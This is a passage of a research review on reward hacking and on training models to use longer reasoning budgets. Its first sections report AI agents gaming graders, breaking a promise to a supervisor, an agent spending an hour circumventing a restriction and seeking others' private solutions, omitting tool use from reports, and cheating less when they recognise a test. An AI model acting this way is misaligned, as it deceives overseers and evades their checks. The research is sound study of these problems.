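An appendix to *SpecBench* describes an earlier study by the same group that followed the problem over a longer search. Agents running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 had 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast each piece ran by itself, while the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it.

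The researchers labelled a result as reward hacking if its visible score improved but its hidden score did not. By that definition, 73.8% of the results were reward hacking. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real improvement grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

The increase with more compute is large, but the label also covers honest work. For example, if a piece of code takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% overall, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that saving. Some of the agents' changes were real exploits, such as turning off calculations that training needs. The figures do not show how many of the 73.8% were real exploits.

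Asking the agents to look for exploits in their own work reduced hacking only sometimes. Two of the four rules tested for when to prompt this review cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to around 60%, and the other two had no benefit. On a second benchmark of scheduling and packing problems, prompting a review after each improvement in the visible score raised the hacking rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Does training teach models to aim at the score?

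The experiments with flawed checkers showed that controlled training on small models can produce shortcuts. For larger commercial models, the best evidence comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

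Reward-seeking here means acting on beliefs about what the grader, the automatic process that scores the model, will reward. This differs from reward hacking. A model can hack rewards by learning one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards what its developers want, so its ordinary behaviour does not reveal the reward-seeking.

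To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to give them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python loop and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its own documents, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

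The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. When early versions described only one party's preference, the models often treated that preference as shared by everyone, so behavior that matched the grader's preference could just as well have been aimed at pleasing the user.

Let *R* be how often the model shows a feature *f*, *G* the grader and *D* the other party. The measure compares the two copies in log-odds:

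$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term comes from the copy that believes that the grader wants *f* and that the other party does not, and the second comes from the copy with the opposite beliefs. A positive result means the model favours the grader.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earliest one did, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the invented documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

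In the next experiment, which had higher stakes than loops, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and breaking the promise made it possible to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
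| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the agent could falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that reward-seeking increased during one production training run, but weaker evidence that outcome-only rewards caused the increase. Højmark and colleagues suspect that these rewards are the main cause, but they had no run with a different kind of reward to compare it with, and OpenAI has not published how it scored o3's rollouts. The model also became more capable throughout the run.

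A comparison of models before and after outside researchers trained them to reward-hack comes closer to isolating a cause. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred loop style was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat on tests made both models more sensitive to a grader's preferences on a harmless style choice, though by very different amounts.

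In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested thirteen commercial and open models on chains of tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while a model from DeepSeek's R1 series took one 13.9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues summarise the benchmark as showing that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so such training does not always produce a high rate.

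None of these experiments ran the same model with several test-time compute budgets. If training has made a model aim for a high score, it should spend extra compute on whatever raises the score, which may be an exploit when the model cannot do the task honestly. Running the early and late o3 checkpoints with increasing budgets would test this directly.

### Agents that don't give up

Long runs can also expose behaviour that short ones don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction. This one often kept trying, and in one case spent about an hour getting past a restriction that had stopped earlier models. In another task, it noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried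 to obtain them.

An agent's chance of finding a way around a restriction depends on both the length of its run and its persistence. If a persistent agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one at each step, it will find one in about 10% of 100-step runs and more than 99% of 5,000-step runs. An agent that stops at the first obstacle never finds one, however large its budget.

Some of the incidents do not fit the pattern of a model trying to raise its score. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. In the hour-long case, the model also had conflicting instructions about where to publish its results. Forgetting a rule or following the wrong instruction can look like ignoring a rule to get a better result.

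OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that checks the whole run rather than each action separately. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The account shows what a persistent agent can do, but it includes no rates and does not describe the model's training rewards, so we can't tell from it how often this behavior occurs or whether outcome-only training caused it.

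### How often current models cheat

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as any action outside the scope of the task. The models did not reliably admit to such actions when asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for cybersecurity tasks, based on 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. At GPT-5.4's rate, ten independent runs would have a 78% chance of including at least one attempt.

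The newest models do much better on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test from the security company Gray Swan that reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, these scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the figures for the Claude models and Grok.

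| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Training capable agents clearly does not have to result in frequent cheating. But Gray Swan's lower rates cannot be read as progress from AISI's, because the tasks and definitions differ. Even a low rate per run leaves some risk for anyone who samples many times. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated independently in 0.8% of attempts at a task, there would be a 55% chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts. Cheating probably clusters in particular tasks, so the chance would be lower on most tasks and higher on a few.

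The same model's cheating rate can also vary widely between tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, environments that offer an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs, over seven times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, nearly all of them in two environments.

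In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark on agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task that was not a honeypot. peralice stresses that these results are quick and tentative. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well. Still, the results raise the possibility that some low cheating rates come from models recognising a test. Apollo Research similarly asks whether the wider decline in visible misbehaviour means models are becoming aligned or just getting better at doing what they believe the grader rewards.

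### When is using a tool cheating?

The rates also depend on what counts as a cheat. Gray Swan counts behaviour that deceives a scorer, such as using a table of memorised answers, but it also counts serious mistakes that don't. In one of its scenarios, for example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

In a chess experiment from November 2026, Hoang (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra plays one game against a strong engine. According to the prompt, the test measures "your ability" and only a win scores. The agent's computer also has a copy of an engine. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

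Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. With this definition, Astra stopped using the engine and lost all five games. Hoang next tried 41 shorter changes and ran the five most promising ten times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. None of these prompts explicitly banned the engine.

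Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous. A model trained to use tools could reasonably treat them as part of its ability, and failing to guess an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. The losses partly support this reading, since a model that would do anything to win would have used the engine under every prompt.

These results do not settle the matter, because a reward-seeking model might also stop using the engine if the new wording led it to expect that an engine-assisted win would not count. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to change what Astra believes about the grader without changing the rule, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

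In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objects that a tester can try 41 wordings and see which one works, but a user cannot. Someone who delegates a real task needs the agent to infer the obvious limits from an imperfect request. On this view, the ambiguity excuses the agent's motives but does not make the agent any safer to use.

Designing the exploit in advance also reduces the ambiguity. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in an existing set of programming tasks, so a program can record whether an agent used one without a human or language model interpreting the run. The benchmark also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent exploits they do not describe. Automatic recording makes it practical to compare thousands of runs at different test-time compute budgets. However, it counts only the planted exploits, and an agent with a large enough budget may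 find others.

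## Can models learn to use longer budgets while only the outcome is rewarded?

Small models can learn to use budgets well beyond their training cap without any reward for intermediate steps, at least on maths problems. Matching the cap to the problems' difficulty helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model keep improving up to twice its cap. The largest extensions, of five times or more, came from having the model work in short stretches, so that it never had to read all of its earlier reasoning at once. Telling a model its budget helps it finish in time, but there is little evidence that this helps at budgets larger than those used in training.

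### Easy problems first, then a higher cap

Setlur and colleagues based their training recipe, e3, on the idea that a model should learn to check and retry on problems it can finish. They split the DeepScaleR maths problems into three equal groups by difficulty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B first on the easy group with a cap of 8k tokens, then on the medium and hard groups with a cap of 16k.

They choose each cap with a rule of thumb:

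$$B^\star = \min\{\,B \ge B_0 \;:\; J(2B) \le \kappa\, J(B)\,\}$$

Here *J*(*B*) is the current model's accuracy on the next set of problems with a budget of *B* tokens, and *B*₀ is a sensible minimum, such as the model's average response length. With *κ* = 1.2, the rule picks the smallest budget at which doubling raises accuracy by at most a fifth. If a model scores 20% at 4k, 40% at 8k and 45% at 16k, the rule rejects 4k and accepts 8k.

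The paper illustrates the rule with Countdown. A model trained on puzzles with three or four numbers and a cap of 256 tokens was tested on puzzles with seven numbers. The rule gave a cap of 1,024 tokens for the next stage, and training with that cap led to nearly the best accuracy at 4,096 tokens. Raising the cap and the difficulty together worked better than raising the cap alone.

The rule played a smaller part in the maths training. Setlur and colleagues had trained on the easy problems at 4k, 8k and 16k before they checked the rule on the finished 8k model. Both 16k and 24k looked safe for the second stage, so they chose between them based on their limited GPU memory.

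The rule also fails to catch a model that has already learned to stop early. A model that stops at 4k tokens gains nothing from a budget of 8k, so it passes the test at 4k. The rule is therefore useful only for a model that still benefits from extra tokens, such as the starting model in the JetBrains experiment. That model's AIME accuracy more than tripled between 8k and 16k, so the rule would have rejected an 8k cap for problems of that difficulty. This fits the findings of Zavidnyi and colleagues and of Wachi and colleagues that a cap's effect depends on how demanding the training problems are.

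The final e3 model scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 35.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, a gain of about two and a half problems out of 30. Its accuracy kept rising up to 32k tokens, twice the largest token limit used in its training. It also used the larger budget better on its own than when the researchers appended "Wait" two to eight times.

Twice the cap is not a demanding test, because the JetBrains models were also still ahead of their starting models at that point. But the comparison is more informative than the ratio suggests, because the starting model probably had little left to gain from a larger budget. According to Setlur and colleagues, Qwen3 models were limited to outputs of about 32k tokens in their later training.

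Training on harder problems seems to raise the difficulty a model can handle, but only up to a limit. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on logic problems of a set depth. Models trained on deeper problems stayed accurate on harder ones, but the two trained at the greatest depths, 12 and 14, fell to near-random performance at about three times their training depth. These results concern problem depth, not token count, so they are only indirect evidence about test-time budgets.

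### Reasoning in short turns

*Reasoning Cache*, the paper by Wu and colleagues, is named after a method that changes how the model generates text, during both training and use:

1. The model reasons about the problem for up to 16k tokens, with the current summary in its prompt. On the first turn, the summary is empty.
2. It writes a new summary of up to 2,048 tokens, based on that reasoning and the old summary.
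3. A program deletes the reasoning and starts another turn from the new summary.
4. After a set number of turns, the answer in the latest reasoning becomes the final answer.

Twelve turns of Reasoning Cache allow 192k tokens of reasoning, but the model never has more than about 20k tokens in its context, plus the problem. It therefore avoids the unfamiliar, very long contexts in which trained models tend to repeat themselves. Stopping early also does less harm, because the program starts another turn anyway. The model still tends to stop early after training, with almost 99% of its reasoning traces ending within 16k tokens.

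In one example, the model had to find distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, with the smallest possible sum. In its summary, the model proposed the squares of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 28, and it began the next turn by checking that proposal. Checking earlier work like this was the most common use of a summary, followed by trying a different approach.

The method helps even without training. On the November 2025 HMMT competition, held after the models were released, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's accuracy was 17 points higher with 12 turns than with one. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 12 points.

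### Training on stored summaries

Wu and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model to reason from summaries. For each problem, the model ran three turns, and the program picked two of the resulting summaries. The model made eight attempts from each, and GRPO rewarded only correct final answers. Since all eight attempts started from the same summary, training favoured those that used it better.

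A second stage of training stores the summaries for reuse. From the second pass through the problems, the model starts from a stored summary and runs three more turns. It can therefore practise its sixth or ninth turn without producing all the earlier turns in the same attempt, and no scored attempt exceeds 16k tokens.

Wu and colleagues report that HMMT accuracy rose from 40% to nearly 70% as the test budget grew from 16k to 512k tokens. The starting model already scored 39.8%, so the rise probably reflects both training and the larger budget. The table helps separate the two effects; "with turns" there means using Reasoning Cache at test time, with a total of 192k tokens for the two competitions and 256k for the other tests.

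| Model | Test method | HMMT, Nov 2025 | AIME 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Ordinary, 16k | 39.8% | 46.0% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Starting model | With turns | 56.7% | 59.4% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO, 32k cap | Ordinary, 32k | 48.3% | 54.8% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO, 32k cap | With turns | 60.2% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained on summaries | With turns | 66.3% | 74.9% | 58.0% | 34.1% |
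| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Ordinary, 81k | 62.5% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 25.7% |

The model trained with ordinary GRPO gained 12 points on HMMT from working in turns, although it had never practised using summaries. Ordinary outcome-only training therefore left it able to benefit from far more tokens when given a suitable procedure for using them. Training on summaries added another 5 to 9 points on the maths tests and less than a point on FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science problems. On HMMT, the difference between the two kinds of training is about two problems out of 30, and most of the improvement over the starting model comes from working in turns, although Wu and colleagues say that ordinary training falls far short of theirs.

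Passing along a record of earlier work may matter more than summarising it. Wu and colleagues also trained models to reread their entire previous response and either refine or verify it. These models scored 61% to 62% on HMMT, about 4 to 5 points below the model trained on summaries. They did nearly as well as that model on the science problems but trailed it by around 14 points on AIME.

Although its developers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking specifically for long reasoning, it did best on AIME with less than half the token budget. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the other three tests, which are less likely to overlap with training data.

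They also tested whether the turns could solve problems that repeated sampling could not, using maths problems that the starting model had failed in all of 256 separate attempts. With 16 attempts of 256k tokens each, the starting model using turns solved 20% of these problems at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. If the earlier attempts ran to about 16k tokens, both approaches had the same total allowance of roughly 4 million tokens. However, the comparison favours the turns because they chose only problems that separate attempts had failed to solve. In a fairer comparison on IMO-AnswerBench, one run of 256k tokens in turns also did much better than a majority vote among 16 runs of 16k.

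### What makes the turns work

Stored summaries mattered most at large budgets. The second stage of training with stored summaries raised AIME 2025 accuracy by 2.7 points at 16k tokens and 9.4 points at 192k, compared with the first stage alone. Without stored summaries, the second stage added only about 4 points at 192k. This is good evidence that the model needs practice with later turns, although the second stage also introduced harder problems.

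Cutting turns from 16k to 8k tokens made little difference in the untrained model, but at 4k, nearly half of the traces were incomplete and accuracy fell substantially. At that length, the summaries held too little progress to build on, so the model tended to start again.

Training for long budgets takes much less compute when the model works in turns. If every attempt fills its budget, ordinary GRPO with eight attempts of 192k tokens would generate about 1.5 million tokens per problem. Reasoning Cache would generate about 300,000, from three turns that produce the summaries and 16 scored attempts of 16k tokens each. The part of the computation that grows with the square of the length shrinks even more, by around 60-fold.

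At test time, each token also takes less compute to generate than in a single long response. But the program runs every turn in its budget, even if the model found the right answer on the first one. Token use rose in proportion to the budget, so someone using this method on easy problems would spend many tokens on unnecessary checking.

### What a summary can lose

A summary works well when long reasoning produces a few conclusions that the model can state briefly. It works less well when the model has to search through many possibilities, because a model that forgets its failed attempts may repeat them. Wu and colleagues expect their method to struggle on such problems for this reason.

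In the square-number problem, for example, the model wrote in its summary that, after many trials, it had found only one valid combination. In the next turn, the model can easily check that this combination uses each digit once, but it cannot check whether the search covered every smaller sum, because the program has deleted the trials. A false claim that the search was complete could therefore pass from one summary to the next.

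Summaries of two or more paragraphs worked best. Accuracy was lower when the summary contained only the answer or when the model reread its full reasoning. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking took over the reasoning or the summarising, it sometimes ignored the summaries or left out important details, and the gains were smaller.

Teaching a model to write better summaries is difficult with an outcome-only reward. Wu and colleagues tried rewarding each summary by how often the next attempts succeeded. A model trained only this way was no better than the starting model, and combining this reward with the usual training made the result worse. An accurate summary of a very hard problem gets no reward if every later attempt fails. Cursor rewards the summaries that Composer 2 writes by the final result of the whole coding task, so its approach may not have the same weakness.

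The usual training rewards each turn only for its own answer, so a turn that produces useful partial results but a wrong answer gets no credit, even if it helps later turns. This may discourage the extended exploration that the hardest problems need.

### Keeping the end of the reasoning instead

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, use a simpler method with no summaries, called Delethink. It lets the model reason for 8k tokens, then deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and the last 4k. The model continues for another 4k tokens, and the cycle repeats. With four continuations, the training budget is 8k + 4 × 4k = 24k tokens.

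When limited to the 24k tokens used in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink did as well as or slightly better than one trained the ordinary way. Above 24k, the ordinary model levelled off, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128k. It solved some AIME 2025 problems only after using as many as 140k tokens.

This is a useful control for the truncation explanation. Both models received 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise, so training penalised unfinished attempts in both. The Delethink model still learned to use a larger budget, possibly because it never has more than about 8k tokens in context. That context gives little indication of whether it has written 20k tokens or 100k, so it would have trouble learning to wrap up as it approached the cap. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest a similar reason why an untrained model reasoned for longer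 with even shorter chunks.

As with Reasoning Cache, some of the benefit was present before training. With Delethink, the starting model kept improving past about 32k tokens, where its ordinary reasoning levelled off. Outcome-only training preserved this ability while raising accuracy.

The researchers also continued training for 150 steps on harder problems with a 96k budget. The resulting model averaged 42k tokens on AIME 2025 and matched or exceeded the 24k-trained model running with a 128k budget. The harder problems may account for some of this improvement.

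Training with an average of 94k tokens of reasoning would take an estimated 7 months on a single H100 GPU with Delethink, compared with 27 months for ordinary training. The saving was modest at the 24k budget, where each training step took 215 seconds instead of 249.

Deleting old reasoning has a similar drawback to summarising it. On small crosswords, two larger models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters, used Delethink without being trained to and did about as well as with ordinary reasoning. On 14 × 14 crosswords, they did worse, presumably because they lost track of words they had already found. This suggests that larger models can work this way, at least on smaller puzzles, but the researchers lacked the resources to train them.

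### Telling the model how much is left

A user who knows the budget in advance could tell the model. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) inserted eight markers into the model's reasoning, one for each eighth of the budget. They first trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to imitate examples containing these markers, then used GRPO with budgets that fell from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. A final stage mixed all the budgets.

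The reward depends on formatting and length as well as the outcome. A correct answer earns 0.7, correct formatting earns 0.15, and a length close to the budget earns up to another 0.15. The length reward drops to zero if a response overruns the budget by a quarter.

The markers worked well for keeping to a budget. On MATH-500, the smaller model finished within 2,000 tokens on 80% of problems after full training, compared with 47% after the first stage of reinforcement learning. Above the largest budget used in reinforcement learning, the trained model gained almost no more from extra tokens than the starting model did. On AIME 2024, going from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens raised the trained model's accuracy by 3.3 points and the starting model's by 3.2, and both ended at 28.9%. This comparison barely tests extrapolation, because the imitation examples had included reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens.

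The final mixed stage may help preserve performance at larger budgets. With a 10,000-token budget, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.2% after the 2,000-token stage, then recovered to 87.4% after mixed training. Each change is a difference of about ten problems, and the model answered each problem only once.

The Beam model's coding results are more encouraging for this approach, although they do not isolate the effect of the effort setting.

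### Scoring the answer at several budgets

Another option is to stop the reasoning at several points, force an answer at each, and reward the correct ones. This is often called anytime training, because the model should have a good answer ready whenever it has to stop. Setlur and colleagues compare their curriculum with this kind of reward, citing *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Qi, Liu and colleagues.

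If *r*(*b*) is the reward for the answer given at budget *b*, and *w* is the weight placed on that budget, the total reward is

$$R = \sum_j w_j\, r(b_j)$$

Suppose a short method is right 30% of the time at 2k, 4k and 8k tokens. A longer method is right 5% of the time at 2k, 20% at 4k and 80% at 8k. If the three budgets are weighted equally, the longer method averages 35% and beats the short one. If half of the weight is on the 2k budget and a quarter on each of the others, it averages 27.5% and loses. Scoring at several budgets can still teach a model to be brief if the designer puts too much weight on the small ones.

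Such training also has a maximum budget, and the model earns no reward for anything it would do beyond that limit. Training should make the model better within the range of budgets it practises, but any improvement at longer budgets would have to come from a more general skill, such as checking and retrying.

### Giving agents a deadline

For an agent, tokens are a poor measure of time because tools can be slow. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a time limit in seconds and a way to check how much time has passed. The best use of that limit depends on how fast the tools respond. In a text-based detective game with instant responses, an 8-billion-parameter model beat larger ones at limits of 50 to 120 seconds because it could take more turns. When every action took about 50 seconds, a 32-billion-parameter model did best in all four games tested.

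Qwen3-8B was trained on imitation data, then with a version of GRPO that takes time into account. On reasoning problems, a late answer earns no reward. A correct answer within the time limit earns 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for using the available time. For example, a correct answer earns 0.8 a third of the way through the limit and 1.0 just before the deadline. This directly encourages the model to use a longer budget, but it also rewards delay that doesn't improve the answer.

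The trained model lengthened its reasoning when it had more time, which ordinary Qwen3 models barely did. It also coped better with tight limits. When the researchers allowed only 75% of the time a model normally took, the trained model finished 53% of AIME problems, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B. Imitation alone reached 47%, but adding ordinary GRPO lowered this to 33%, so the model needed a reward that depended on the deadline.

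In the games, the trained agent scored far higher than Qwen3-8B, and scores rose with budgets of up to 200 steps. But the agent had trained on all four games, so it could have scored well by learning where the rewards are in each one, without any general skill at using time. Ma and colleagues also do not report the time limits used in reinforcement learning, so readers cannot tell whether scores kept rising beyond the largest training budget. On machine learning tasks, extra time made little difference because the first few programs usually determined the result.

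### How far beyond training the methods reach

| Method | What it relies on | Main cost | Largest training budget | Largest test budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3 | Problems sorted by difficulty; a model that checks answers well | Trial runs to set the caps | 16k tokens | 32k |
| Reasoning Cache | Progress that fits in a short summary | Extra turns on problems already solved | 16k per turn | 512k |
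| Delethink | Recent reasoning that contains what the model needs | Rereading 4k tokens after each reset | 24k in total | 128k |
| BudgetThinker | A user who knows the right budget | Imitation data; a length reward | 6k, or 10k in imitation | 10k |
| Timely Machine | Accurate timing | Imitation data; a reward for using time | Not reported | 3 times normal reasoning time; 200 game steps |

Reasoning Cache extends the total reasoning behind an attempt at most eightfold from training to testing, and probably less. Its figures imply a 32-fold extension only if a whole test run is compared with a single training turn. During training, the model already reasoned from summaries of three earlier turns, which could represent 48k tokens of work, and stored summaries could represent much more. For Delethink, where both figures cover the whole run, the extension is just over fivefold.

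Both methods have been tested mainly on problems that a model can solve by thinking alone. An agent's summary would also have to record what the agent has changed in its environment. Without that record, the agent may send the same payment twice, whereas a maths model that forgets a failed calculation wastes tokens by repeating it. Wu and colleagues suggest that summaries could help with noisy feedback in coding, but they did not test this. The clearest evidence so far that an agent can use more turns than it had in training comes from CANOPY, which stopped at twice the training limit.

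## Do rewards for intermediate steps work better?

In small models, rewards for intermediate steps have usually beaten outcome-only training, by 1 to 14 percentage points. There is much less evidence that they help a model use a larger compute budget than it trained with. The main test of this in maths gave mixed results. Among agents, the clearest case is a coding model that trained with 3 turns and kept improving when given up to 25.

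### Four meanings of "process reward"

Researchers use the term "process reward" for four different things. Suppose a coding agent tries a fix, the fix fails a test, and the error message reveals the real cause of the bug. The table shows how each kind of reward would score that step.

| Basis of the reward | Question it answers | Score for the failed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the step free of errors? | Low, because the fix was wrong |
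| Progress | Did the step raise the chance of success? | High, because the agent now knows the cause |
| Shared credit | Did attempts containing this step tend to succeed? | Depends on how those attempts ended |
| Approval | Would a person or model reviewing the step endorse it? | Probably high, if the test was a cheap way to learn |

Judging correctness or approval requires information that the final check does not provide. A program can estimate progress and shared credit from the final check alone, so rewards based on them are much cheaper to produce. But these rewards have the same loopholes as the check. If editing the test file makes an attempt pass, the edit counts as progress.

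Early research on maths focused on correctness. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback produced about as many correct final answers as step feedback, with less labelling. To get sound reasoning as well, they needed either step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of its correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

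Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps and trained a reward model on them. When it chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. Both reward models only selected finished solutions, so the result does not show what happens when a language model trains against a step-level reward model and can learn to exploit its mistakes.

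### Measuring progress through a long response

A model can write a dozen correct steps that bring it no closer to an answer. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MRT, a method that rewards progress instead of correctness.

The researchers first checked whether existing models make steady progress. They split the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model into segments, starting a new one at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". At several points, they told the model that time was up and made it answer. In responses with 6 to 10 segments, accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. In responses with 41 to 45 segments, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell. Stopping the model earlier and taking a majority vote among several forced answers often worked better than letting it continue.

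Harder problems tend to produce longer responses, which may partly explain the flat curve but not why an earlier vote did better. The model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so these results are only indirect evidence about outcome-only training.

Qu and colleagues measure wasted effort as regret, a term from reinforcement learning for how far a method falls short of the best one available. Let *J*ⱼ be the chance that a forced answer after segment *j* is correct, and *J*ⱼ* the best chance that any fine-tuned version of the model could reach in as many segments. The regret over *k* segments is

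$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(J_j^{*}-J_j\right)\right]$$

Nobody knows *J*ⱼ*, so training cannot minimise this directly. MRT instead adds a bonus for each segment's change in the chance of success to the usual reward *r* for a correct final answer, with a weight α:

$$R = r + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(J_j-J_{j-1}\right)$$

Suppose the model has a 0.1 chance of answering correctly before it reasons, and chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after three successive segments. The last column below assumes that the best possible model would always be right, as Qu and colleagues do when they measure regret.

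| Segment | Chance of success afterwards | Progress bonus | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the final answer is correct, outcome-only training reinforces all three segments equally. The progress bonus favours the second segment and gives nothing for the third. A segment that lowered the chance from 0.5 to 0.3 would lose 0.2, even if the model later recovered.

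The bonuses add up to 0.4, which is the final chance minus the initial one. A model that reached 0.5 in its first segment and then wrote two more segments that were useless would also get 0.4, although its regret would be only 1.5 instead of 1.8. Adding up the bonuses at the end of a response does not favour faster progress, so the training method has to compare what happens at particular points.

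In the reinforcement learning version, a program cuts a response after a random segment and samples several attempts from there. Half continue reasoning and half answer immediately, and GRPO compares the attempts. After segment 1 in the example, answering immediately succeeds 20% of the time and continuing succeeds 50%, so continuing gets an average advantage of about +0.31. After segment 2, both succeed 50% of the time, so on average training favours neither.

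A second version uses imitation. It finds the point in each response where progress was greatest, makes the model answer there, and trains on the shortened response if the answer is correct. In the example, it could drop the third segment.

### Accuracy and token use

Qu and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters that already reasoned at length. The table gives average accuracy over five maths tests.

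| Model | Before training | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

The paper describes MRT's improvement as two to three times that of outcome-only training. The ratio is right, but both improvements are small, and MRT's lead over GRPO is about one point. With DeepScaleR, its largest lead on any one test was 2.7 points on AIME 2024, or less than one problem out of 30.

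MRT also used more compute during training because it sampled extra answers to measure progress. Qu and colleagues did not give GRPO the same total compute and list that comparison as future work. Some of the one-point lead might disappear if GRPO got more rollouts.

The savings in tokens are larger. The MRT-trained version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the original model's majority-vote accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens on AIME 2024 and about a quarter on the easier MATH-500. Most of that saving does not depend on the progress bonus, since GRPO needed only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT. A simple length penalty also shortened DeepScaleR's responses but lowered its average accuracy to 50.8%.

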